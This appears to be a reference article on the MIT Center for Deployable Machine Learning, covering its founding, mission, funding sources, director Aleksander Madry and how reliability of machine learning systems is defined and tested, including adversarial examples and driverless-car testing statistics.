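# The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and its reliability agenda

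## The Center and the ideas it started from

The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML, or the Center) is a research center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. The Center's founders wanted to make such programs dependable enough to use outside the laboratory, for instance in cars and hospitals, where a wrong output can hurt someone. The Center started around 2019 within the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide initiative that MIT launched in 2018 to study natural intelligence and apply the findings to artificial systems.

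Public documentation of the Center is limited to a one-paragraph mission statement, short entries in MIT's annual reports, a profile of Madry and some directory pages. Madry's research group and other MIT programs worked on the same subjects and are better documented, so it is easy to mistake their work for the Center's.

### Models, tests and how they mislead

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To train it, engineers feed it inputs for which they already have the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the values step by step to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The inputs and their labels are the training data. Deployment means putting the trained model to use where its outputs affect people or other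 systems.

A large enough model can memorize its training data, so a high score on that data proves little. Engineers therefore hold some examples back as test data and measure the trained model on those. The usual measure is average accuracy. For a model f and n test inputs x with labels y, it is the number of cases in which f(x) = y, divided by n. A model that gets 950 of 1,000 test images right has an accuracy of 95%.

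A high average accuracy can hide poor performance on some kinds of input. Suppose 90% of the test images show daylight scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the model is right on 99% of the daylight images and 60% of the night images. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. If a company then uses the model only at night, the model will be wrong on 40% of images. The error rate rises only because the mix of inputs has changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the test score estimates accuracy only on similar data.

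Unlike distribution shift, which can happen by accident, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In symbols, f(x) = y but f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is a change too small for a person to notice or care about. Ordinary test sets contain no inputs altered by an attacker, so average accuracy does not measure this problem. A stricter score counts an input as correct only if f(x + δ) = y for every δ up to some permitted size. Since δ = 0 is permitted, the strict score can never be higher than the ordinary one, and it can be far lower. Researchers usually mean a score of this kind when they refer to worst-case rather than average-case performance.

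Catastrophic risk means the possibility of very large, hard-to-reverse harm from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The Center's founding documents are about failures in ordinary use, such as those that cause a car crash or a misdiagnosis, and do not use the phrase "catastrophic risk". People disagree about whether the two concerns call for different research, and Madry has held jobs devoted to each.

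### The symposium of November 2018

Most of the Center's agenda predates the Center. On November 20, 2018, the Quest and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) held a Symposium on Robust, Interpretable AI, where six faculty members spoke and 40 students presented posters. Martineau (2018) interviewed Madry about the symposium in *3Q*. Madry was already a lead faculty member of CSAIL's Trustworthy AI initiative, so the subject had some institutional support at MIT.

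Madry said that researchers had long struggled to reach even decent average-case performance, and that now that they had made progress, attention was moving to the worst case. He was building tools to train object-recognition systems that still work when someone has manipulated the images. He also wanted to know how much reliability and security researchers can build into a model, and what they must give up to get it. He said this tradeoff was a theme of all the talks.

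His colleagues took different approaches to the problem. Luca Daniel was developing a way to measure how resilient a deep learning system is in key situations. Deep learning, which uses models with many layers of computation, was behind most of the recent progress. Stefanie Jegelka worked on training and showed how to make a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that together produce realistic images, withstand manipulation of its inputs. Antonio Torralba, who directed the Quest at the time, demonstrated a tool that identifies which nodes in a network respond to a particular thing, such as a door. Tommi Jaakkola chose in advance a property that would make a model understandable, then trained the model to have it. One such property is local linearity, which means that close to any given input the model behaves like a weighted sum that a person can read, while the network as a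 whole stays flexible.

David Sontag's talk on medicine bears most directly on deployment. He described a huge collection of chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health that people had expected to transform the automated diagnosis of lung disease, until a skeptical radiologist found widespread errors in the labels. He also warned about gaps in hospital records. A major disaster, for example, can reduce the data available on emergency patients, and a model that ignores the change will predict badly. Madry drew the general lesson that any guarantee rests on assumptions, and that the common assumption that training data represent the real world "tends to be too optimistic".

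The Quest's chapter in MIT's Reports to the President for 2018–2019 lists what was almost certainly the same event under the title Workshop on Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems (MIT, 2019). Madry and Torralba organized it, and about 200 people came. The Quest's leaders counted it among the meetings meant to develop their "moon shots", long-term projects on the big questions about intelligence. But the four moon shots they described concerned common sense in robots, language learning, groups of people and computers, and brain-inspired hardware. None concerned robustness, which may be partly why it got its own center.

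### How firm is the date?

The year 2019 is a sound inference from the documents. None of them records it outright.

The Center does not appear in the 2018–2019 chapter, the earliest place one would expect to find it. The chapter covers the Quest's partnerships with IBM, the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime and the insurer Liberty Mutual, along with a clinic for machine learning in health. It refers to an announcement Facebook made in September 2019 as a past event, so editing continued into that autumn. Either the Center did not exist in September 2019, or it was too new or too informal for the Quest to list.

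The Center existed by March 2020, when MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way* described it as "recently founded" by Madry and his colleagues within the Quest. MIT (2020) later called it "new" in the Quest's chapter for 2019–2020, but neither source gives a founding date. Together, the documents suggest that the Center started between the autumn of 2019 and March 2020. It could have started earlier in 2019 if the Quest's leaders simply didn't mention it, and confirming the date would require a dated launch announcement.

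### The mission statement, clause by clause

The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning states its mission in three sentences, and the wording has lasted almost six years. A blogger copied the sentences into *MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning*, a post from March 2020, and they also appear on MIT CSAIL's page *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, dated January 21, 2026.

The opening sentence describes how the impressive, often "super-human" performance of state-of-the-art systems leads people to expect that machine learning will revolutionize nearly every aspect of life. The Center itself put "super-human" in quotation marks, and Madry explained the doubt behind them to MIT News. People take these models to be superhuman, he said, but the models "didn't actually solve the classification problem we intend them to solve". His group had found that models trained to tell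 cats from dogs rely on features that people do not use. Altering those features makes the model consistently mistake cats for dogs, though nothing that matters to a human viewer has changed.

To meet this expectation, machine learning must be "robust to a variety of random and adversarial corruptions". Random corruptions include sensor noise, blur and typing errors. An adversarial corruption is a change that someone has chosen to do the most damage. A model may withstand random noise and still fail under attack, because a small random change will rarely happen to be one that fools the model, while an attacker can search until he finds one. The word "corruptions" is a little narrow, though, because it suggests a spoiled version of a normal input. When a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to see older patients, the inputs change without being spoiled, so this kind of distribution shift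 fits the clause only loosely.

"Reliable decision-making" is the vaguest of the conditions, because the Center does not specify a measure, time span or set of circumstances for reliability. It does at least refer to decisions, which are distinct from predictions. If a model predicts a 30% chance of cancer, a person or another piece of software still has to decide whether to operate.

The system must also be understandable and easy to work with, even for people with no expertise in machine learning. Researchers want to look inside a model to find where it went wrong, while users want to work with it without studying the subject. Madry combined both aims when he told MIT News that he wanted to open the black box, see how it works "and pack it back up" so that people could use it without needing to understand the inside. A method that helps one group may not help the other. A map of the pixels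 that influenced a prediction helps an engineer fix the model, but it may well not help a nurse understand the prediction.

The last sentence gives the goal, which is to bring together the expertise and effort needed for systems "safe, robust, and reliable enough to be confidently and responsibly deployed". "Enough" means the standard depends on the use, so a program that sorts holiday photos can be less reliable than one that steers a car. Deploying a system "confidently" requires evidence in advance. In the same interview, Madry admitted that this evidence was missing for critical applications like cars and health care, because "we don't understand enough to have sufficient confidence in it". Deploying "responsibly" includes considering whether to deploy at all. Madry pressed that question on his students, who in his experience were often too keen to build things to think about the consequences.

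The Center does not define "safe", but the surrounding words suggest accidents and attacks during normal use. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than those its designers or users intended. This omission does not imply that the Center rejected those concerns. The examples that Madry and his colleagues used in those years came mostly from image recognition and medical diagnosis, where such concerns hardly arise.

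### Why most AI was not ready

MIT made the argument more bluntly in the Quest's 2019–2020 chapter. It wrote that self-driving cars and real-time translation may seem close, but most AI systems "aren't ready for prime time", and it gave three reasons.

One of the three problems is that the systems tend to fail outside the narrow settings for which engineers designed them. This describes distribution shift, and it covers the new scanner and the older patients better than "corruptions" does. Other examples are Sontag's emergency-room case and the vision model that works well by day and badly at night. This problem is the hardest of the three to test for before deployment, because a tester has to guess what the unfamiliar conditions will be.

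Vulnerability to malicious interference comes next. Adversarial examples are the obvious case, but the phrase is broad enough to include tampering with the training data. How much this vulnerability matters depends on who would gain from an attack. According to Martineau, the uses Madry had in mind in 2018 included self-driving cars and software that filters malicious content. People who write such content have a reason to attack the filter every day. A program that reads X-rays has fewer likely attackers, and mislabeled scans or missing records are probably the bigger worry there.

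The remaining reason, that AI "may carry unexpectedly high societal costs when scaled", differs from the others because a system can impose such costs while doing exactly what its designers intended. It was given without an example, but arithmetic can illustrate it. An error rate of 1% means ten wrong answers in a thousand cases and a million in a hundred million. Scale also removes alternatives. If one bank's model wrongly rejects an applicant, she can try another bank, unless that bank uses the same model. No training method that makes a classifier more robust will fix this. Madry seems to have seen it as a matter for law and policy as well as engineering. He was taking part in discussions about regulating machine learning, and told MIT News that "sometimes we underestimate the cost it may have on society".

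The two founding texts differ slightly. The mission statement does not mention social cost, unless the word "responsibly" covers it. The annual report calls for AI that is "robust, trustworthy, and socially responsible", but its reasons leave out ease of use for non-experts. A year later, in the Quest's chapter for 2020–2021, MIT (2021) dropped the reasons and wrote that the Center works toward AI that is "robust, reliable, and safe for real-world deployment". The entry is only two sentences long, so the edits are weak evidence of a change, but the technical part of the agenda appears in every version.

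All of this is a program set out in administrative reports and on a website. The 2019–2020 chapter also states that the next generation of systems would need "a radically different approach", but does not describe it. The evidence that models fail in these ways, and methods of preventing those failures, are in the research papers, most of which came from individual groups.

### Place at MIT, fields and members

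The Quest, which also ran a paid membership program for companies, hosted the Center as a "research affiliate". In 2019–2020 it had two other affiliates, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the collaboration with Liberty Mutual. In the following year's chapter, only the Center and the Liberty Mutual collaboration kept that label. The Quest joined the MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing in January 2020 as one of its research arms. CSAIL also lists the Center as one of its research centers.

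Being an affiliate suited the Center because the Quest was turning toward a different subject. After the move to the College, the Quest's leaders reorganized research around "missions", each of which had to start from a domain where natural intelligence outperforms current AI. Part of the Center's agenda could have met that requirement, since people cope better than models with unfamiliar surroundings, and Madry had praised this flexibility at the time of the 2018 symposium. But malicious attacks and social harms are harder to present as questions about natural intelligence.

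MIT named four fields of expertise among the Center's faculty: interpretability, security, computer vision and applied machine learning. Interpretability is the study of how to make a model's workings or individual outputs understandable to people. Security adds the attacker's point of view. Computer vision, in which programs extract information from images, was the field where researchers had studied adversarial examples most closely. Applied machine learning connects the work to users in medicine, transport and elsewhere. Neither the annual reports nor the news profile names any member apart from Madry, but the four fields closely match the program of the 2018 symposium, so Torralba, Jegelka, Sontag and the others on that program may have been the Center's first members.

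*Chandler Squires*, a graduate student's page in the MIT CSAIL directory, is one of the few sources that name anyone in the Center besides Madry. The page, last updated in August 2024, lists Squires in the Center and Madry as its lead. A "+7" beside Madry's name probably stands for seven more people. If so, the Center was about the size of a single research group, though the directory may count students and leave out faculty with only a loose connection.

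### The Center since 2021

There is little record of the Center after 2021. Even the chapter for 2020–2021 lists no project, event, publication or grant under the Center's name. The chapter does mention Madry a second time, as co-leader of a Quest mission on collective intelligence with Thomas Malone of the MIT Sloan School of Management. Its members wanted to know how groups of people and AI systems can make better decisions together. That question has some bearing on deployment, but the mission was a project of the Quest.

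Madry testified before the US House of Representatives in March 2023, and his official biography, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*, lists him as Director of the Center and co-lead of the MIT AI Policy Forum. CSAIL still listed him as the Center's lead in August 2024, when he already had a job elsewhere. The CSAIL page of January 2026 invites people interested in the work to write to the group leads, though its date may only reflect a rebuild of the laboratory's website. The Center's own site has a mission statement and a team section, and its text contains no notice of closure. MIT therefore still presents the Center as an existing unit, but the documents don't show how much work has gone on under its name in recent years.

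### Its director

Madry studied computer science and physics at the University of Wrocław in Poland, at first intending to program video games, and then moved to MIT for a doctorate in the theory of algorithms. In his dissertation he solved several long-standing problems in graph algorithms, and it won MIT's 2011 prize for the best doctoral thesis in computer science. He spent a year at Microsoft Research New England and three years teaching at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne before joining the MIT faculty in 2015. He took up deep learning only then, because, as he told MIT News, "it seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why". In 2018 his group published an influential method for making models more resistant to adversarial examples.

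In 2023 he joined OpenAI to lead its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and greater autonomy. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. In Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, chief executive Sam Altman spoke of a "very important research project". AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, citing The Verge, reports that Madry left in May 2026, intending to start a venture on the economic implications of AI. In October two Argentine outlets reported his return, in La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) and Duran San Juan's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). In the announcement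 on X that Duran San Juan quoted, Madry wrote that making AI more useful to people had seemed the most important thing to work on when he left, but that progress had since entered a different regime and the safety of increasingly capable AI had to become a central priority.

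## Companies and funders behind the work

No public document names a sponsor of the Center. Companies paid for programs of the Quest, which hosted the Center, and Microsoft, the US military and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy all paid for research by Madry or his colleagues. Nothing shows that any of this money passed through the Center.

### The search for the Center's own money

The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning lists no sponsors or partners on its site, and neither does MIT CSAIL on its page about the Center. MIT described the Center in its annual reports without stating its budget. In the 2019–2020 chapter, MIT listed the Quest's membership program and its three affiliates, including the Center, then wrote that with "these combined sources of income" the Quest spent $2.3 million that fiscal year. Taken literally, this means the Center brought in money of its own. But MIT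 gave a separate spending figure for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, $6.4 million, and none for the Center, so the wording may just be loose. The Quest's private donors gave for other purposes. The largest gift, $10 million from David Siegel, was for the Quest's research missions, and $5 million from Eric Schmidt was for AI education.

Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgments, so a sponsor of the Center might appear there. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, credited the National Science Foundation (NSF) and fellowships from Google and the Sloan Foundation. The group had more corporate funders by 2019, when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* listed Microsoft, Intel, the MIT-IBM lab and a fellowship from the chipmaker Analog Devices, alongside NSF. *Editing a classifier by rewriting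 its prediction rules* (2021) lists Open Philanthropy, the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Its only corporate funding was one doctoral fellowship each from Google and Facebook. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) lists no corporate funding.

The Center does not appear in any of these acknowledgments. But four papers from one group are a small sample, and a company that paid for the Center's staff or events would not appear in them.

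In July 2020, as the Center's director, Madry gave companies a talk called "Why Do ML Models Fail?" at *Frontiers of AI/ML* (2020), an event run by the MIT Industrial Liaison Program, which connects MIT with industry. The talk is not evidence that those companies paid him.

### Memberships in the Quest

The Quest sold companies three levels of membership. These were the terms and the number of members that MIT reported for 2019–2020:

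| Tier | Price and term | Total | Members | What the company got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $275,000 a year for three years | $825,000 | 8 | MIT events, access to students and other talent, previews of research and tools |
| Exploratory | $1 million a year for three years | $3 million | 1 | The same, plus research projects developed with Quest researchers and engineers |
| Visionary | $5 million a year for five years | $25 million | 1 | Joint projects with faculty and students, early access to results, the option of sending its own researchers to MIT |

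A Discovery member therefore bought contacts and information, while the more expensive memberships also bought a part in the research.

At these prices, ten members would pay $8.2 million a year, far more than the $2.3 million the Quest spent. The gap is probably partly because many members belonged through other MIT units. Of the ten Discovery members MIT counted in the 2020–2021 chapter, only two were the Quest's own. Seven were affiliated with the MIT-IBM lab and one with the MIT Energy Initiative, which also brought in the oil company Shell at the Exploratory level. Some of the fees may never have reached the Quest's accounts, and MIT did not report passing any on to the Center.

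Liberty Mutual, the Visionary member, joined in April 2019 for a membership fee of $25 million over five years. The fee funded a research program with its own calls for proposals on subjects such as computer vision, fairness, data privacy and risk-aware decision-making. In the first year the company solicited 23 proposals and funded seven, for $2 million. In fiscal year 2021 it awarded ten grants worth $4.5 million. The program overlapped with the Center's interests but was separate from it and had a different head, Aude Oliva.

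The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was much larger, an investment of $240 million over ten years. In its first three years it awarded 93 grants across 23 departments, laboratories and centers. It was also separate from the Center and had its own leaders from MIT and IBM. The 2019 acknowledgments show that the lab supported Madry's group, but that support was for one member's research, not for the Center itself.

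### Microsoft's collaboration with MIT

The Trustworthy and Robust AI Collaboration (TRAC) was the corporate program closest to the Center's agenda, but it had no formal link to the Center. It was a partnership between CSAIL and Microsoft Research. Madry was its faculty lead and sat on its program committee with Daniela Rus, the director of CSAIL, and Eric Horvitz and Evelyne Viegas of Microsoft. According to MIT CSAIL, TRAC funded its first projects in 2018, before the Center existed.

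There were five projects that year. Madry's was called "Towards ML you can Rely on". Stefanie Jegelka worked on machine learning with theoretical guarantees, Ankur Moitra on robust algorithms, and Tamara Broderick on Bayesian methods, which attach a measure of uncertainty to each answer. Rus led a project on making models more efficient and easier to explain.

The five projects of 2019 were more varied. Vinod Vaikuntanathan and colleagues studied how to train models on data that stay private, and Martin Rinard's team studied how to test and verify neural networks. Mohammad Alizadeh's team aimed to have programs learn safely by trial and error while running a computer network. Cathy Wu's team looked for ways to judge an autonomous system's decision rule before it is used on the road, using data gathered under a different rule. John Guttag and Horvitz worked on high-stakes predictions.

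MIT CSAIL lists only MIT researchers on the 2018 projects, but every 2019 project includes at least one person from Microsoft. The company seems to have moved from paying for research to taking part in it, unless MIT CSAIL left Microsoft's people off the earlier list.

Microsoft also gave the researchers computing time on Azure, its cloud service. MIT CSAIL does not state the value of this time or how much money each project received. The partners met for workshops in Cambridge and in Redmond, where Microsoft is based. The third workshop, announced in Microsoft Research's *Trustworthy and Robust AI Collaboration (TRAC) Workshop* (2020), was an invitation-only online event on June 22 and 23, 2020, and included updates on all ten projects. Two colloquia followed, one in December 2020 on what robustness means in machine learning and another in May 2021 on causal inference.

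Papers by two of the teams illustrate the work. In both cases, the connection to Microsoft's funding is inferred from the papers' authors and subjects.

Rus's project used coresets, which are small weighted samples that stand in for a much larger set. Her team had applied related ideas to pruning, which shrinks a trained network so that it can run on a small device. An engineer removes the weights that matter least, retrains the rest and repeats, checking that accuracy on the test data stays the same. In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues asked whether that check is enough. They defined a network's "prune potential" as the largest share of its weights that can be removed without raising its error rate by more than half a percentage point. They measured it on ordinary test images and on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and the like.

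For VGG16, an image-recognition network, the prune potential was 98% on ordinary images and about 81% on corrupted ones. For a second network, WRN16-8, it was also 98% on ordinary images but fell only to about 96% on corrupted ones. An engineer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary test images would have thought the two equally safe to prune. Under some kinds of noise, a smaller network's prune potential fell almost to zero, even though people could still easily recognize the pictures. Retraining with corrupted images recovered much of the loss, but those corruptions were of the same general types as the ones in the test. The researchers advise against any pruning if the data may shift unexpectedly during deployment.

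Rinard's project dealt with verifiers, programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists within a permitted distance of an input. Such a proof would be the strongest possible evidence of robustness. But many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of each calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this rounding. They took an image for which a verifier had certified the network and changed its brightness until the certificate only just held. They then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to fooling the network, and made tiny random changes to the altered image until accumulated rounding errors changed the network's answer.

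Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five software implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them they found an adversarial example that the verifier had declared impossible. One implementation, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing against an attacker who looks for such cases. These numbers don't estimate how often failures would happen in normal use, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify. Verifiers can account for rounding, but then the proof holds only for a particular implementation and may no longer apply if an engineer switches to faster software.

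### Government grants and Open Philanthropy

The largest documented sums for Madry's own research came from governments. Witnesses before the House of Representatives must disclose federal and foreign-government money received in the previous 36 months for work related to the hearing. Madry (2023), in *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, reported $3,657,619 from DARPA for a project called "Guaranteed Robust Artificial InteLligence". He also reported three grants from the Air Force Research Laboratory, worth about $1.15 million together, and $100,000 from NSF, which brings the federal total to about $4.9 million. A further $775,000 came from Singapore for research that uses synthetic environments to make models more robust and easier to explain. These figures are a rough guide to his grant income, because some may be for projects that ran longer than three years. The form does not cover money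 from companies.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1.43 million over three years to MIT for Madry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It did not name the Center in the grant's recipient or purpose.

Open Philanthropy used the same description for grants of $330,000 to Carnegie Mellon University for Zico Kolter's work and $330,792 to Stanford University for Dimitris Tsipras, who had worked on Madry's Microsoft project. The funder was evidently backing a line of research, though it gave Madry more than four times as much as either of the others. Robustness was a small part of its spending on AI at MIT. Its list of grants to the university includes four made between 2020 and 2025 for research on AI trends and impacts, totaling about $20.3 million.

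### Did company money steer the research?

Companies want products that work, so their money might draw researchers toward near-term reliability and away from more distant dangers. A sponsor could have this effect without interfering with anyone's results. It chooses among proposals, as Liberty Mutual did when it funded seven of 23. Researchers learn what the sponsor likes and propose more of it, and students join the projects that can pay them.

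In *The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence Corporate Consortium (SQI-Corp)*, the MIT Quest for Intelligence promises companies in its current middle membership tier that the projects they fund will stay "deeply relevant to your organization's strategic roadmap". Few companies plan more than several years ahead, so research that fits their plans will mostly concern systems they already have or expect to build soon.

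Liberty Mutual's grants paid for software to analyze the language of insurance policies, tools to retain employees by matching them with jobs inside a company, and a study of how manufacturers and suppliers share data. These are an insurer's or an employer's problems, and only some of them have much to do with reliability. So if the funding influenced the research, it did so in favor of the sponsor's business.

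Microsoft's ten projects were closer to the Center's subject. Their titles refer to safety, robustness, privacy and uncertainty, but none refers to catastrophic risk. In its report on a workshop with the company, MIT CSAIL quoted no one who wanted to study such risk. Rus said at the workshop that fears of intelligent machines "taking over" were misdirected and that the real issue was trust, including who is accountable for a machine's decisions. But Rus ran a university laboratory and may well have held this view before Microsoft provided any funding, since the company could have found researchers who already agreed with it.

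For Madry's group, the dates support that explanation. The 2017 paper on resisting adversarial attacks came out before Microsoft funded the first TRAC projects. Google supported some of its authors, but through fellowships, which usually leave the choice of subject to the researcher. Microsoft, Intel and the MIT-IBM lab later started and stopped funding the group, while robustness remained a central subject. DARPA also funded work on robustness. It has no product to sell, but as a military agency it has its own reasons to want systems that an enemy cannot fool.

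The Open Philanthropy grant is stronger counter-evidence, because a funder worried about the dangers of advanced AI chose to pay for the same kind of research. Corporate money alone therefore can't explain the interest in robustness. But Madry was already well known for this work when the grant came, so it doesn't show what he would have studied without his earlier sponsors. Those sponsors could also have had a subtler influence on which robustness problems his group took up.

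Company money probably helped an existing agenda grow and did not create it. That judgment rests mostly on Madry, whose funding is the best documented, and it may not hold for colleagues who relied more on a single sponsor. A better test would compare the proposals Microsoft funded with those it rejected, but MIT CSAIL lists only the funded ones. There is therefore no way to tell whether Microsoft rejected work on catastrophic risk or nobody at MIT proposed any.

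## What "deployable" and "reliable" mean

The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning calls for reliability but gives no measure of it. Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. A figure that leaves out any of these parts is hard to interpret. An elevator that is "99.9% reliable" might fail on one trip in a thousand or be out of service one day in a thousand.

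Reliability depends heavily on the length of time, which Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, measured in miles. If a car has a probability F of failing in any given mile, its reliability over that mile is R = 1 − F. Over n miles it is Rⁿ, provided that a failure in one mile doesn't affect the next. A car that fails on average once in a million miles has about a 99% chance of driving 10,000 miles without a failure, but only about a 37% chance of driving a million. One owner may never see the car fail, while a company with a thousand such cars could see a failure every week or two.

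### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Unlike accuracy, reliability is defined over a period of time. If a program reads prescriptions with 99% accuracy, its errors are independent, and a pharmacy gives it 300 prescriptions a day, it will get through a whole day without a mistake only about one day in twenty. An inaccurate system can still be reliable. A screening program that flags every cancer and half of the healthy scans is only about 50% accurate if 1% of patients have cancer. But if its required function is to make sure that a radiologist looks at every cancer, it performs that function every time.

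Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs change. A camera that inspects bottles under a fixed lamp may work for years, then fail when someone replaces the lamp. Such a camera is reliable under its stated conditions but not robust to new lighting. A classifier that is right on 60% of clear images and 59% of blurred ones is very robust to blur, but few people would rely on it because it is wrong so often.

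Safety is about avoiding harm. A driverless shuttle that stops and calls for help whenever its sensors disagree may never hurt anyone, but it is unreliable if it often strands its passengers. An infusion pump that always delivers the dose a nurse enters is reliable, even when the nurse misplaces a decimal point and the dose is deadly. If the pump's makers changed its required function to include refusing dangerous doses, delivering that dose would count as a reliability failure. How far reliability and safety overlap therefore depends partly on how carefully someone specified what the system has to do.

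### From reliable to deployable

Calling a system deployable means judging that it is reliable enough for a particular use. That judgment requires a specified task, stated operating conditions, evidence that the failure rate is acceptable, and a plan for the failures that will still happen. For example, a hospital using a program that moves urgent chest X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue would need to define "urgent", list the scanners and patients the program will handle, and measure on its own scans how many urgent cases the program misses. If a radiologist reads every scan by the end of the day anyway, a miss delays the reading by some hours, so the hospital can accept a higher miss rate than if nobody read the scans the program didn't flag.

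*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) turned similar requirements into a procedure. It adapted NASA's readiness levels, which rate the maturity of spacecraft technology, into a scale from 0 to 9 for machine learning. Levels 0 to 2 cover research, from a first idea to tests on simulated or public data. At Level 3 the team writes sounder code, and at Level 4 it tries the technology on real data from a possible application. Level 5 is the handover from researchers to product developers, a step many teams skip. At Level 6 the developers write product-quality code and check it against changes in the data, and at Level 7 they connect it to existing systems. At Level 8, "flight-ready", they demonstrate that the final form works "under expected conditions" and decide whether to deploy it. At Level 9 they deploy it and keep monitoring the data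 and the model's performance.

Two of the rules are stricter than common practice. A system is rated at the level of its least mature part, so an excellent model that depends on an untested data pipeline is not ready. After any change to a component or module of the deployed version, the team must return to Level 7 or earlier.

The team also keeps a card for each technology, recording its intended use and assumptions. Lavin and colleagues' example is a program that helps experts inspect brain tissue for cancer. It classified the five main types of brain cancer with more than 97% accuracy but was still only at Level 4. According to the card, the accuracy holds only if new images come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, so a hospital with another sensor would have to retrain the whole model. A human expert must also always take part.

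This framework covers the task, the conditions and what to do after deployment well. It is weaker on the acceptable failure rate, because its levels set no maximum. Teams write their own requirements, so a team with lenient ones could reach Level 8 with a poor system. The framework is supported by case studies in fields such as medical diagnostics and particle physics, which illustrate the process but can't establish that it reduces failures. Lavin and colleagues also accept that some problems in real-world data can't be anticipated, and they recommend a period in "shadow mode", in which the new model runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs.

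### How much testing proves a low failure rate

Even a perfect test record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

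For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is right at the bound would still pass one such test in twenty.

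The rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Three million video frames from one sunny road are nowhere near three million independent trials, and no number of ordinary trials shows how a system will handle an attacker who chooses the inputs. Some harms are also too rare to sample. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites, among standards from other industries, the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with flights alone would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also model the ways a system could fail. That is harder with a neural network, because its behavior comes from many learned values rather than from parts with known failure rates.

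Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

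Since real cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that this rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. The second distance gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
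|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. If the cars had only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

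These distances are minimums. Engineers will change the cars during a test that lasts years, so the early miles will come from older versions. Human driving also changes, and the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove such cars safe by test driving before selling them. They recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and other methods, running pilot studies, and adopting regulations that change as evidence comes in.

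### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo has since driven distances that the test fleets of 2016 could not have covered, mostly by putting its cars into service and collecting evidence as they drove. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By those figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than similar human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

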